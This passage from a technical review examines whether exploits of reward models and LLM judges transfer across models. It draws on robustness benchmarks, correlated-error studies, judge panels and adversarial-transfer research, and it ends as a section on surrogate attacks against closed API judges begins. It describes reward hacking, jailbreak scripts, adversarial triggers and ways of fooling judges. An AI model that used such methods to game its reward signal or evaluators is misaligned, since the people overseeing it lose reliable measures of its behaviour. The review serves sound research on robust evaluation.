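| Add Markdown structure | 9 | −0.49 to 0.91 |
| Lengthen the responses | 4 | −0.38 to 0.77 |
| Add spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 3 | −0.17 to 0.25 |
| Add quotation marks and other emphasis to the prompt | 2 | −0.15 to 0.31 |

Translation and synonyms weakened most models, and Zang and colleagues suspect that reward models have overfitted to the wording and style of winning responses in their training data. Their results partly contradict this. For synonyms, Skywork's two Gemma-based reward models, with 27 billion parameters, had effect sizes of 0.03 and 0.04, while its four models built on Llama or Qwen, with 8 billion parameters, ranged from 0.35 to 0.45. If Skywork trained them all on similar preference data, the difference in effect size came from the base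 model or its size.

However, *reWordBench* also tested a Gemma-based and a Llama-based Skywork model, and paraphrasing lowered their accuracy by 15 and 16 points. The Gemma-based model was also the most sensitive of the ten models to typos. The more robust model therefore differs between the two benchmarks, and the source of this weakness is unclear.

A drop in a reward model's confidence also doesn't always change its decisions. Three reward models were tested in both Zang and colleagues' study and *reWordBench*. Adding a username or web link had effect sizes of 0.17 to 0.27 for these models in the first study, but similar additions lowered their accuracy by at most 2 points in *reWordBench*.

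Zang and colleagues tested whether these falls in confidence matter for training. They chose five reward models with large falls and five with small ones, and trained two policies against each, one on ordinary prompts and one on noisy prompts with encouragement to vary its style. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers. The larger a reward model's falls, the worse the policy trained on noisy prompts did against the other (rank correlation −0.88). Choosing models from the two extremes makes the correlation look stronger than it would be across all 26 models, but the direction is probably right.

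Wu and colleagues reduced this sensitivity by training a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The average loss across all the rewrites that applied to easy chat prompts fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the original pairs fell by 3.1 points. The training also helped with rewrites that were nothing like paraphrases.

### Format, length and tone

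Fewer models share a bias towards a particular format. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, nine of the ten models became less accurate. Scores fell for the correct responses and rose for the wrong ones, so the models had been rewarding the box itself.

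The size of the loss depended on the developer, not the base model. Skywork's four models lost 15 to 23 points, although one is built on Gemma and three on Llama, and two are generative reward models. The other six models lost at most 13 points, and five of those are built on Llama. The likely source is therefore Skywork's preference data or training procedure. An ensemble of models from several developers should reduce this bias more than an ensemble of Skywork models built on different base models.

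On chat prompts, Markdown significantly weakened nine of the 26 models that Zang and colleagues tested, but made one of Skywork's newer Llama-based models considerably more confident (effect size −0.49). Averaging across models reduces errors like these, where models react to the same feature in opposite ways.

Length is the best-known bias of reward models, yet lengthening the responses weakened only four of the 26. The test may miss this bias, because if both responses in a pair become longer, a general preference for length raises both scores and largely cancels out. Lengthening only the worse response would be a better test. The T5 experiments, in which policies doubled the length of their summaries despite an ensemble, are stronger evidence that reward models can share this flaw.

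*HARVE* (2026) used a more direct test, pairing good responses with versions designed to exploit reward models. Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs overall, but every model did poorly on at least one kind of manipulation. One of the worst was hedge stripping, which removes expressions of uncertainty. One small Llama-based model preferred the good response in only 21% of these pairs, and another Llama-based model in 40%. These two results do not show that all eight models prefer answers without hedges. The paper does not test where such a preference comes from, but it could easily come from preference data, because annotators may favour a confident answer that they don't have time to check.

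### Weaknesses that differ between models

Process reward models can be insensitive to corrupted reasoning in different ways. Tiwari and colleagues also ran fixed tests on two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen. Rewording a solution or changing its verbosity moved nearly all scores by less than 0.1, so neither model had much length or style bias.

The reward models did worse when GPT-4o inserted false assumptions into the reasoning. The Qwen model cut some scores from nearly 1 to nearly 0 but left many others almost unchanged. The Skywork model's scores fell less sharply on the whole. In the earlier test that attached solutions to the wrong questions, the Skywork model detected the mismatch and the Qwen model did not.

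Their training objectives may explain this, though the two models also differ in other ways. Skywork's model estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, which depends on the question. Qwen's is trained to identify the first wrong step, so it may miss a solution to another question if every step is correct in itself.

The flaws matter during training. When Tiwari and colleagues trained policies against process reward models on competition problems, the policies earned average rewards above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute 43% of the reward gain to style and conclude that the reward models detect fluent reasoning more than correct reasoning. This conclusion fits the training results better than the fixed tests, since a model that judged only fluency would not have noticed a mismatched question.

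Results were even more uneven for jailbreak scripts, which tell a language model to play a character without rules. Wu and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in four such scripts and checked whether the ten models still preferred a refusal. Seven never lost more than 14 points. The other three each lost more than 40 points on at least one script, and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Self-taught Evaluator lost 82 on one. Two of the ten came from the same developer and were built on Llama, but one lost at most 2 points and the other lost 31 to 50. An ensemble that used the median score would resist these scripts.

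*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) is a rare test that doesn't rely on a list of suspected flaws. It had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, which was about 128,000 tokens for the Llama-based models and 256,000 for the Gemma-based ones. The rankings differed substantially, even between models from the same developer, and the paper concludes that reward models are not interchangeable.

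Some of the lowest scores were strange. The smallest Gemma-based model gave "pathologist" −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31, and a plural word for Black people also scored −9.25. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically undervalued references to several identity groups, and they suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. If annotators mostly see such words in offensive text, a reward model could learn from their preference data to penalise the words themselves.

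The models also overvalued common tokens, probably because pretraining teaches a base model how frequent each token is. Both flaws may be shared errors, even though the models' exact rankings differ.

### Similar failure rates and identical failures

Testing a fixed list of manipulations tends to find flaws that reward models share. Researchers test for length, typos and empty openings because earlier work found them in some model, and they rarely list a flaw unless someone has seen it more than once. The searches in the previous section found a different flaw in each of three reward models, and the exhaustive test of single words also found large differences between models. Most of the other surveys would have missed such flaws, so their results are better evidence that some weaknesses are common than that most are.

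The choice of models has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues took their models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, and Christian and colleagues took nine of their ten from its top twenty. Developers who compete on one benchmark have reasons to use similar data and base models, so their models may share more flaws than the models in an ensemble designed for variety.

Similar failure rates also don't show that models fail on the same items. After the format swap, Skywork's Llama-based reward model preferred the wrong answer in 27% of the mathematics pairs and its Gemma-based one in 29%. They could have failed together on anywhere from none of the pairs to 27% of them. An ensemble would be very effective if they never failed together and nearly useless if they did so on 27% of the pairs. Only very high failure rates guarantee that two models share many failures. With misleading code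 comments, the two weakest models preferred the wrong program in 90% and 85% of pairs, so they must have failed together on at least 75%. For the other flaws, researchers need each model's result on each item to measure the overlap.

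## How often models from different developers make the same errors

Public leaderboards often keep every model's answer to every question, and several teams have used these records to measure how often models from different developers make the same errors. Nobody was trying to fool the models in these studies, so the results are only indirect evidence about exploits.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

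Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. This leaves out questions that both got right, on which any two good models agree.

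When both models in a pair answered a HELM question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

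Random choice is a weak baseline because one wrong option is usually more plausible than the rest, which could produce much of this agreement even between models with nothing in common. The cause hardly matters for an ensemble, since a wrong answer that every member chooses is a shared error either way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even higher agreement. When models failed a question in its legal benchmark, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

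Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of a pair go with more agreement. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On HELM, how often two models make the same errors depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they share a developer. Two strong models from different companies share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. Developers tend to pick strong models as judges, so they choose from the group whose errors overlap most.

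Models sold by different companies may be the same underlying model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

In a third dataset, twenty models rated how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to what a reward model does. Each model's error was its rating minus a human rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Noise in the human ratings inflates this figure, as Afrin and Shihab showed for any noisy reference measure.

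### Judges favour models that resemble them

When one model judges another, it can mark wrong answers they share as correct. Kim and colleagues used each developer's most accurate model on HELM to grade the other models, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models.

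Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this also happens when the judge reads free text. They first needed a measure of similarity that does not rise merely because both models are accurate. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over questions, and c_exp is the probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. If the models give the correct option average probabilities a₁ and a₂, and each question has m options, then

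c_exp = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)·(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

Suppose two models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If both are 80% accurate, independent models would agree on 65%, and κ is 0.42. If both are only 50% accurate, independent models would agree on 33%, and κ is 0.70. The same raw agreement is much stronger evidence that the weaker models are similar.

Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions in two forms. The multiple-choice form provided the similarity scores. In the free-text form, nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. Judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between acceptance rate and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since better models resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example,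 Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice form.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. A causal test would require making a model less similar to a judge without also changing its ability, and nobody knows how to do that.

They also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The trend agrees with the HELM result above and suggests that ensembles of leading models will become less diverse as the models improve, unless developers deliberately counteract this.

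### How many votes a panel is worth

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for combining models from different developers. It compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three small models: Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. The judges decided whether answers matched a reference answer. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human raters beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

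| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. But it beat its best member by only 0.014 and 0.004 on the first two, and on HotpotQA Haiku alone did better. Most of the lead over GPT-4 therefore came from using models that were already better at this task. GPT-4 was also sensitive to its instructions, and its kappa on Natural Questions rose to 0.725 when the prompt told it not to overthink. The better argument for the panel is that it was first or second on every dataset, while no single member was best on all three.

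Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much independent information such a panel provides. Nine judges from seven developers answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The majority label from 100 people counted as the correct answer to each question. Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges and averaged it over all 36 pairs. The average was 0.39 on the first dataset, which gives 2.18 under the formula for the effective number of judges. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a set of preference pairs from RewardBench gave 1.99.

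The panel was right on 72.0% of questions in the first dataset, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation that gave the judges the same error rates but made them independent, and allowed for some questions being harder, the panel was right on about 94%. Asking the judges to reason before answering slightly raised the average correlation between their errors, to 0.46.

Part of the low count arises because many of these questions have no clear answer. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, a judge that picks the second label counts as wrong. To allow for this, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares 32 judges with the full spread of human labels on the same three datasets. By this measure, the panel matched people about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen annotators would. With right-or-wrong scoring, it was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes, no more than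 Kohli's panel of nine. Adding judges therefore achieves very little even after allowing for ambiguity.

### Does mixing developers help?

*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce data, and reports how strongly errors correlate within and between model families. Kohli and Chen also report this, and their figures here come from 15 models.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
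|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, language inference | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *SynthAVE*, e-commerce labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Mixing model families helps in every row, but usually only slightly. In the first row, it raises the maximum effective number of judges, 1/r, from 2.3 to 2.6. The increase is larger in the last row, from 1.9 to 2.9, probably because some of the 21 configurations used the same model with different prompts.

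In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges and reduced the effective number of independent judges from 2.18 to 1.93. If the average correlation had stayed the same, removing two judges would have reduced that number only to 2.09, so the remaining seven must have been more correlated than the full panel, with an average correlation of about 0.44. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on HELM, where more accurate models shared more errors.

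Choosing judges for a panel by their measured errors works better than choosing them by developer. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with weaker models, ranked 15th to 32nd. Suitable swaps raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and its effective size, a measure of how varied the errors were, by 25% to 56%. The improvement appeared in all eight tests, but finding the right swaps requires questions with human labels.

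Later studies disagree about whether a mixed panel beats its best member. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Chen tried every group of three from 15 models and found that on harder questions, voting did on average 10 points worse than the group's best member. But when the members were about equally accurate, a mixed group of three beat three samples from the single best model by 2.7 points. Differences in quality among panel members probably explain much of the disagreement. Verga's three judges were close in quality, so none of them made the panel worse.

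A panel that must agree unanimously can be much harder to fool than any of its members, even if it grades poorly. On Kohli's first dataset, the best single judge mislabeled 28% of questions. All nine judges agreed on the same wrong label for only about 3% of questions, and on the right label for 29%. Requiring unanimity would therefore let through about a tenth as many wrong labels as the best judge does, but would also reject 60% of the best judge's right labels.

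### Why pairs do not predict the whole group

Pairwise figures do not determine how often all the models in a panel fail together. In the earlier example, two ensembles had the same pairwise transfer rates, but the share of one member's exploits that fooled all the others was 6% in the first and 50% in the second.

In Chen's data on the mathematics questions described earlier, a prediction from the average correlation is exact by construction for two models. It falls steadily further short as models are added, and is too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. A statistical model fitted to each pair's own correlation did hardly better.

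The statistical model assumes that each model on the panel has a hidden continuous score and fails when that score falls below a cutoff, so it requires the correlation between the hidden scores, which was 0.78. Using the ordinary correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results, 0.53, gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.16%, when the true rate was 5.2%. Effective-number estimates like Kohli's correctly use the ordinary correlation, but they are not a sound basis for calculating the probability that the whole panel fails.

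Question format also affects how often models fail together. Chen removed the answer options from the multiple-choice science questions on which joint failures had disappeared, then asked the questions again, using five language models to grade the answers. All the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions (12.7%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 22%). One explanation is that with four options and dozens of models, at least one model usually guesses the right answer. Most of the studies above used multiple-choice questions, so they may understate joint failures in open-ended writing, which is what reward models usually score.

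### From typical inputs to optimised ones

Studies of ordinary errors measure how often model B errs where model A errs, on inputs chosen without regard to any model's score. Transfer experiments instead measure how B scores inputs that were chosen because A overrates them, often by a wide margin.

The first figure predicts the second if the two models' errors are related in the same way at the extremes as elsewhere. This was roughly true of the T5 reward models when researchers picked the best of up to 64 summaries. But reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that rarely or never appear in an ordinary sample. A correlation measured on that sample cannot describe them, so the prediction can be too high or too low.

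**Reward models can share ordinary errors without sharing exploits.** Suppose reward models A and B overrate the same 100 of 10,000 ordinary responses. A also gives a very high score to any response that ends with a certain string of symbols, which appears in none of the 10,000. A policy trained against A learns to add the string, and B is unaffected. The models' errors on ordinary responses overlap completely, but the exploit's transfer rate is zero. In Afrin and Shihab's terms, the search found a large private error that ordinary responses never triggered. The synthetic experiment by Bukharin and colleagues comes close to a real example. Their attacker fooled one of two closely related reward models on every held-out prompt, and the two models' ordinary errors were probably very similar.

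**Two judges' errors can look independent on ordinary answers even when the judges share an exploit.** Suppose two judges each misgrade 50 of 1,000 real answers, with 3 in common. Chance alone would give an average of 2.5 in common, so their errors look independent. Both judges also accept an answer that consists only of the words "Thought process:", which is not among the real answers. A policy that discovers this exploit against one judge also fools the other. The near-empty answers that fooled both Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B may be a real case. Zhao and colleagues did not report how strongly the two judges' ordinary errors correlate, so their result shows that a shared exploit can lie outside ordinary data, but not that the correlation on ordinary data was low.

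Correlation on typical inputs is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on transfer, but some shared exploits can be seen directly on those inputs. On about 29 of Kohli's 1,000 questions, all nine judges chose the same wrong label. A policy rewarded by that panel would get full marks for the wrong answer to those questions without needing any unusual text.

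## What image classifiers and language model attacks show about when exploits transfer

Correlations between ordinary errors don't settle whether exploits transfer, and few teams have scored one reward model's exploits with another. Researchers who attack image classifiers, however, have measured transfer for more than a decade. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and that the same altered picture, called an adversarial example, often fooled other classifiers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used transfer to attack systems that outsiders can't inspect. The attacker sends inputs to the target, trains a surrogate model on its answers and develops the attack on the surrogate. With 800 queries, such attacks made Amazon's commercial classifier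 misclassify 96% of altered inputs and Google's 89%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Pictures altered to fool one network fooled another in 61% to 95% of cases.

Transfer is not always this high. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the source model, the target model and the dataset.

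### Close decision boundaries

Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits. Networks A and B learned from the same 30,000 images but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from 30,000 other images. The table shows how often each network misread test images that the team had altered to fool A.

| Change to the images | Network A | Network B (same images, other layer sizes) | Network C (other images, same layer sizes) |
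|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged by about 60% | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Even the 43% is nearly all due to transfer, given the base rate from random noise. Sharing training images mattered more than sharing layer sizes. The size of the change to the image also mattered a great deal. Liu and colleagues saw the same on ImageNet, where very small changes that fooled one network transferred poorly.

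A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible images where its answer changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how far apart the boundaries lie for two digit-reading networks, a source used to design the attack and a target. An image moved in the direction that fools the source reached the source's boundary after 1.64 units on average, and the target's boundary was only 0.32 units from that point. An attack that moves the image 5 units crosses both. Training the target to resist adversarial examples widened the gap to 0.63 units, still too small to stop the attack.

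The smallest change that fools model A moves an input just past A's decision boundary, which is often not far enough to cross model B's. For reward models, the boundary corresponds to the score above which a response counts as an exploit. A response that barely passes A's threshold is less likely to pass B's than one that A overrates by a wide margin. Adv-RM's attacker gained little by going far past the threshold, which is another reason to expect its exploits to transfer poorly.

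For one pair of digit-recognition networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular directions in which changing an image fooled the source network, and 25 of these also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the numbers were 15 and 2. They also built a variant of the digit dataset on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, which shows that two models can both be easy to fool without being fooled by the same inputs.

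### Shared but fragile features

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that transfer depends only on where the two models' decision boundaries lie relative to the altered input. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't explain why separately trained models would have boundaries in the same place.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed an early explanation for transfer, that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same training data. Liu and colleagues' results on ImageNet count against this. The directions in which their networks were most sensitive were perpendicular to one another, although the networks' decision boundaries still lined up well.

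Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models learn the same predictive but fragile features. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let f(x) be some measurable property of the input x, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and fragile if an attacker who may add any small change δ can reverse the relationship:

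E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] < 0

Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, even a fragile one. Two models trained on similar data will therefore learn many of the same fragile features, and an attack that manipulates one of these will fool both.

The team tested this by slightly altering each picture in a ten-class dataset so that a standard classifier put it in a wrong class, then labelling it with that wrong class. A person would see, for example, dogs labelled as cats. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 44% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for a network trained normally. The invisible changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

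The team then trained five network architectures on a dataset of this kind, made with one source network. The source's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from the dataset. But fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues describe a set that Preetum Nakkiran designed not to transfer, and networks could not learn a good classifier from it.

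Summary length is both useful and fragile in this sense. It helped predict people's choices in the TL;DR data, but a policy can lengthen a summary without improving it, as the policy trained against Eisenstein and colleagues' pretrain ensemble did.

### Image attacks that did not transfer

Newer results are much less favourable to attackers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that take both images and text. They searched for image jailbreaks, which are images that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, by using the model's gradients to adjust an image until harmful answers became likely. Claude 3 Opus graded the answers.

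The search succeeded on every model the team attacked, usually within 500 steps. The resulting images had almost no effect on other models, even when the source and target shared a vision component or a language model. There were two partial exceptions:

- **Extra training data.** Some models started from identical weights, but the targets also trained on additional datasets. The harmfulness score of the targets' answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model.
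- **Later copies of the same model.** An image optimised against a model after one pass through its training data still worked somewhat on copies saved soon afterwards. After three passes, the score was about 40%, close to the 30% the model reached without an attack.

Attacking several models at once did not help against unrelated targets. In each of three trials, an image optimised against eight models broke all eight and none outside the group. When the eight were near-copies of the target, the attack was almost as strong as a direct attack on the target, except when the target had gone through an additional training stage.

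Breaking eight models also took about as many steps as breaking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the images don't transfer because they give the attacker so much freedom. A string of 20 tokens can take about 10^100 values, whereas one of their images can take about 10^2,000,000, so a search can find an image that breaks any given set of models without exploiting a weakness that models in general share. They didn't test this explanation, and they say that a better search might still find images that transfer.

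### Text attacks transfer inconsistently

An adversarial trigger is a string of tokens, usually nonsense, that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make a language model answer it. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that triggers found on open models also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the triggers on 13 open models. They measured how much more often a model gave a harmful answer with the trigger than without it.

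Triggers found on Vicuna, an open chat model, worked to some extent on a few other models. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling, the average increase was zero. Triggers did not reliably transfer even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), calls transfer "poor and inconsistent".

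How easily a target was fooled depended heavily on how developers had trained it to refuse. The models that resisted best were trained on preferences, through reinforcement learning or a related method. Models trained only to imitate good answers were much easier to fool, both with triggers found on other models and with triggers found on the models themselves. Meade and colleagues made one such model by fine-tuning a Llama 2 base model on the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. Without triggers it was about as safe as the original, giving harmful answers to 0.2% of unsafe requests, but a direct search for triggers broke it within a few steps.

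These results measure both transfer and how hard each model is to attack. On the preference-trained models, many searches found no trigger that worked even on the source model, so there was nothing to transfer. Those models also resisted direct attacks, so a trigger from another model may have failed on them because they are hard to attack, not because the models share no weaknesses. The team tested one search method and stopped each run after 24 hours.

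### Attacks on shared inputs and on private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose an explanation for why image jailbreaks fail to transfer between models while attacks on classifiers and some attacks on text do. A data-space attack alters the input, which every model receives in the same form, whereas a representation-space attack alters one network's internal numbers, whose meaning is specific to that network.

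The argument starts with a network that turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers φ(x), and computes its output as a weighted sum of them:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network stores the same information as internal numbers Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and has weights Qᵀw. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both equally. But if an attacker adds δ directly to the internal numbers, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ).

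For example, suppose the first network represents an input as (3, 5) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. The second stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (5, 3), and has weights (0, 1), so its output is also 3. Adding (1, 0) to each network's representation raises the first output to 4 and leaves the second at 3.

If Q is a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first network is as likely to lower the second network's output as to raise it. Its effect on the second network is typically √(2/(πH)) times as large as on the first, which is about 1.2% with H = 4,096 internal numbers. A reward model's last step is also a weighted sum that gives one number, so the argument applies directly to reward models.

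Gupta and colleagues tested the idea in three kinds of model. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks that changed the pictures worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the attacked ones, while attacks that changed the internal layers mostly failed to transfer. In language models, they optimised a "soft prompt", a set of 80 internal vectors that stands in for ordinary words, and it had little effect on models other than the one attacked. In vision-language models, they replaced the image with a text trigger, which they optimised against two models and tried on 14 others. It succeeded in up to 100% of cases on some targets and never on others, and worked best when the source and target shared a language model.

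An image counts as a representation-space attack here because each vision-language model learns its own small connector network, which translates the image into the language model's internal numbers. When the team optimised the connector's output directly, against the language model alone, the attack did transfer.

Soft prompts also transferred between models with similar internal vectors. The team fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, producing 13 variants including the original. Soft prompts optimised on one variant often worked as well on the others. The average cosine similarity between the variants' internal vectors was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

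Gupta and colleagues' evidence has gaps. The soft prompt attacks varied a lot between runs, and the networks in the proof differ from each other in much simpler ways than real networks do. The team also took the contrasting result for text attacks on plain language models from Zou and colleagues. That result is more optimistic about transfer than Meade and colleagues' findings. The vision-language models may have been unusually easy targets, since Schaeffer and colleagues note that building such a model can accidentally remove its safety training. Gupta and colleagues' claim is best read as meaning that an attack on the shared input can transfer but does not have to.

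### Predictions for reward models

No experiment has tested the following predictions directly.

**Exploits that rely on visible content or style should transfer widely.** Length, confident wording and claims of quality are visible to people and predict preferences in many datasets, so different reward models should learn to favor them. Text classifiers offer some support. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) searched for natural-sounding phrases that fooled one type of sentiment classifier. These phrases lowered the accuracy of a different type by 14% to 51%, and also worked on a classifier trained on another set of reviews. The surveys of public reward models fit the prediction too, although they tested flaws that researchers already suspected were common.

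**Token patterns tuned to one network should transfer less, especially between different base models.** A search over 2,048-token nonsense responses has far more freedom than a search over 20-token triggers, so it can fit the peculiarities of one model. Gupta and colleagues' argument doesn't settle whether these responses transfer, because nonsense text is still an input that models share. The argument applies better to TOMPA, whose token numbers stand for different text in each model's vocabulary, so the models don't really share an input.

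**Fragile exploits should transfer better within a finetune ensemble**, because its members' representations are probably aligned, like those of the 13 Llama variants. But Adv-RM's success with two such reward models suggests that some exploits won't transfer.

**Low transfer between members is unlikely to protect an ensemble from an optimiser that sees all their scores.** The eight vision-language models shared almost no exploits, yet one image broke all of them. A policy trained against an ensemble also searches for exploits that work on every member at once, though it lacks gradients and has to write text. A reward model kept out of the ensemble would have a better chance of catching such an exploit, just as models outside the group of eight resisted the image.

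**Shared flaws should be easier to train away than flaws unique to one model.** *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that the adversarial examples hardest to resist through training were also the least likely to transfer. If reward models behave similarly, a developer could train away the shared flaws and rely on an ensemble to catch more of the rest.

### Where the analogy is weak

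An adversarial image has to look like the original, which keeps its correct label fixed and limits the attacker to features that small changes can alter. A policy can produce any response, so it can exploit large, visible features such as length and structure. Different reward models are more likely to respond to these features in the same way, so transfer could be higher than for images. The correct score also changes with the response, so researchers need a separate measure of quality to tell an exploit from a real improvement.

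Reward models also give a score, whereas classifiers choose a label. An attack on a classifier usually counts as successful if it causes any mistake, but an exploit of a reward model has to raise the score. That is closer to a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong label. Liu and colleagues found that targeted attacks almost never produced the intended label on another network until the researchers optimised them against several networks at once. But a score can only go up or down, so an exploit of one reward model has a fair chance of raising another's score by luck.

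Another difference is that most attacks in this literature follow gradients, while a policy in ordinary training starts out writing fluent text and the KL penalty keeps its output close to that text. The policy's exploits should therefore look more like the readable flaws than like nonsense triggers.

The language models that best resisted transferred triggers also resisted direct attack. TOMPA's success against two highly ranked reward models suggests that reward models are less robust. Low transfer to well-defended chat models is therefore weak evidence that transfer between reward models will be low.

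## Attacks learned on an open model and used on closed judges

Many leaderboards use judges that outsiders can access only through a paid API, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. An attacker cannot read such a judge's weights, and millions of trial queries would be expensive and conspicuous. The surrogate method avoids both problems. The attacker downloads an open model, prompts it to grade texts as the closed judge would, and searches for an added phrase or writing style that raises its grades on many different texts. The attacker then sends altered texts to the closed judge. This works only if exploits transfer between models from different developers.

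### A few added words

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, were the first to try this on language model judges. They learned the attack on FlanT5-xl, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, and tested it on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, of which only GPT-3.5 is closed.

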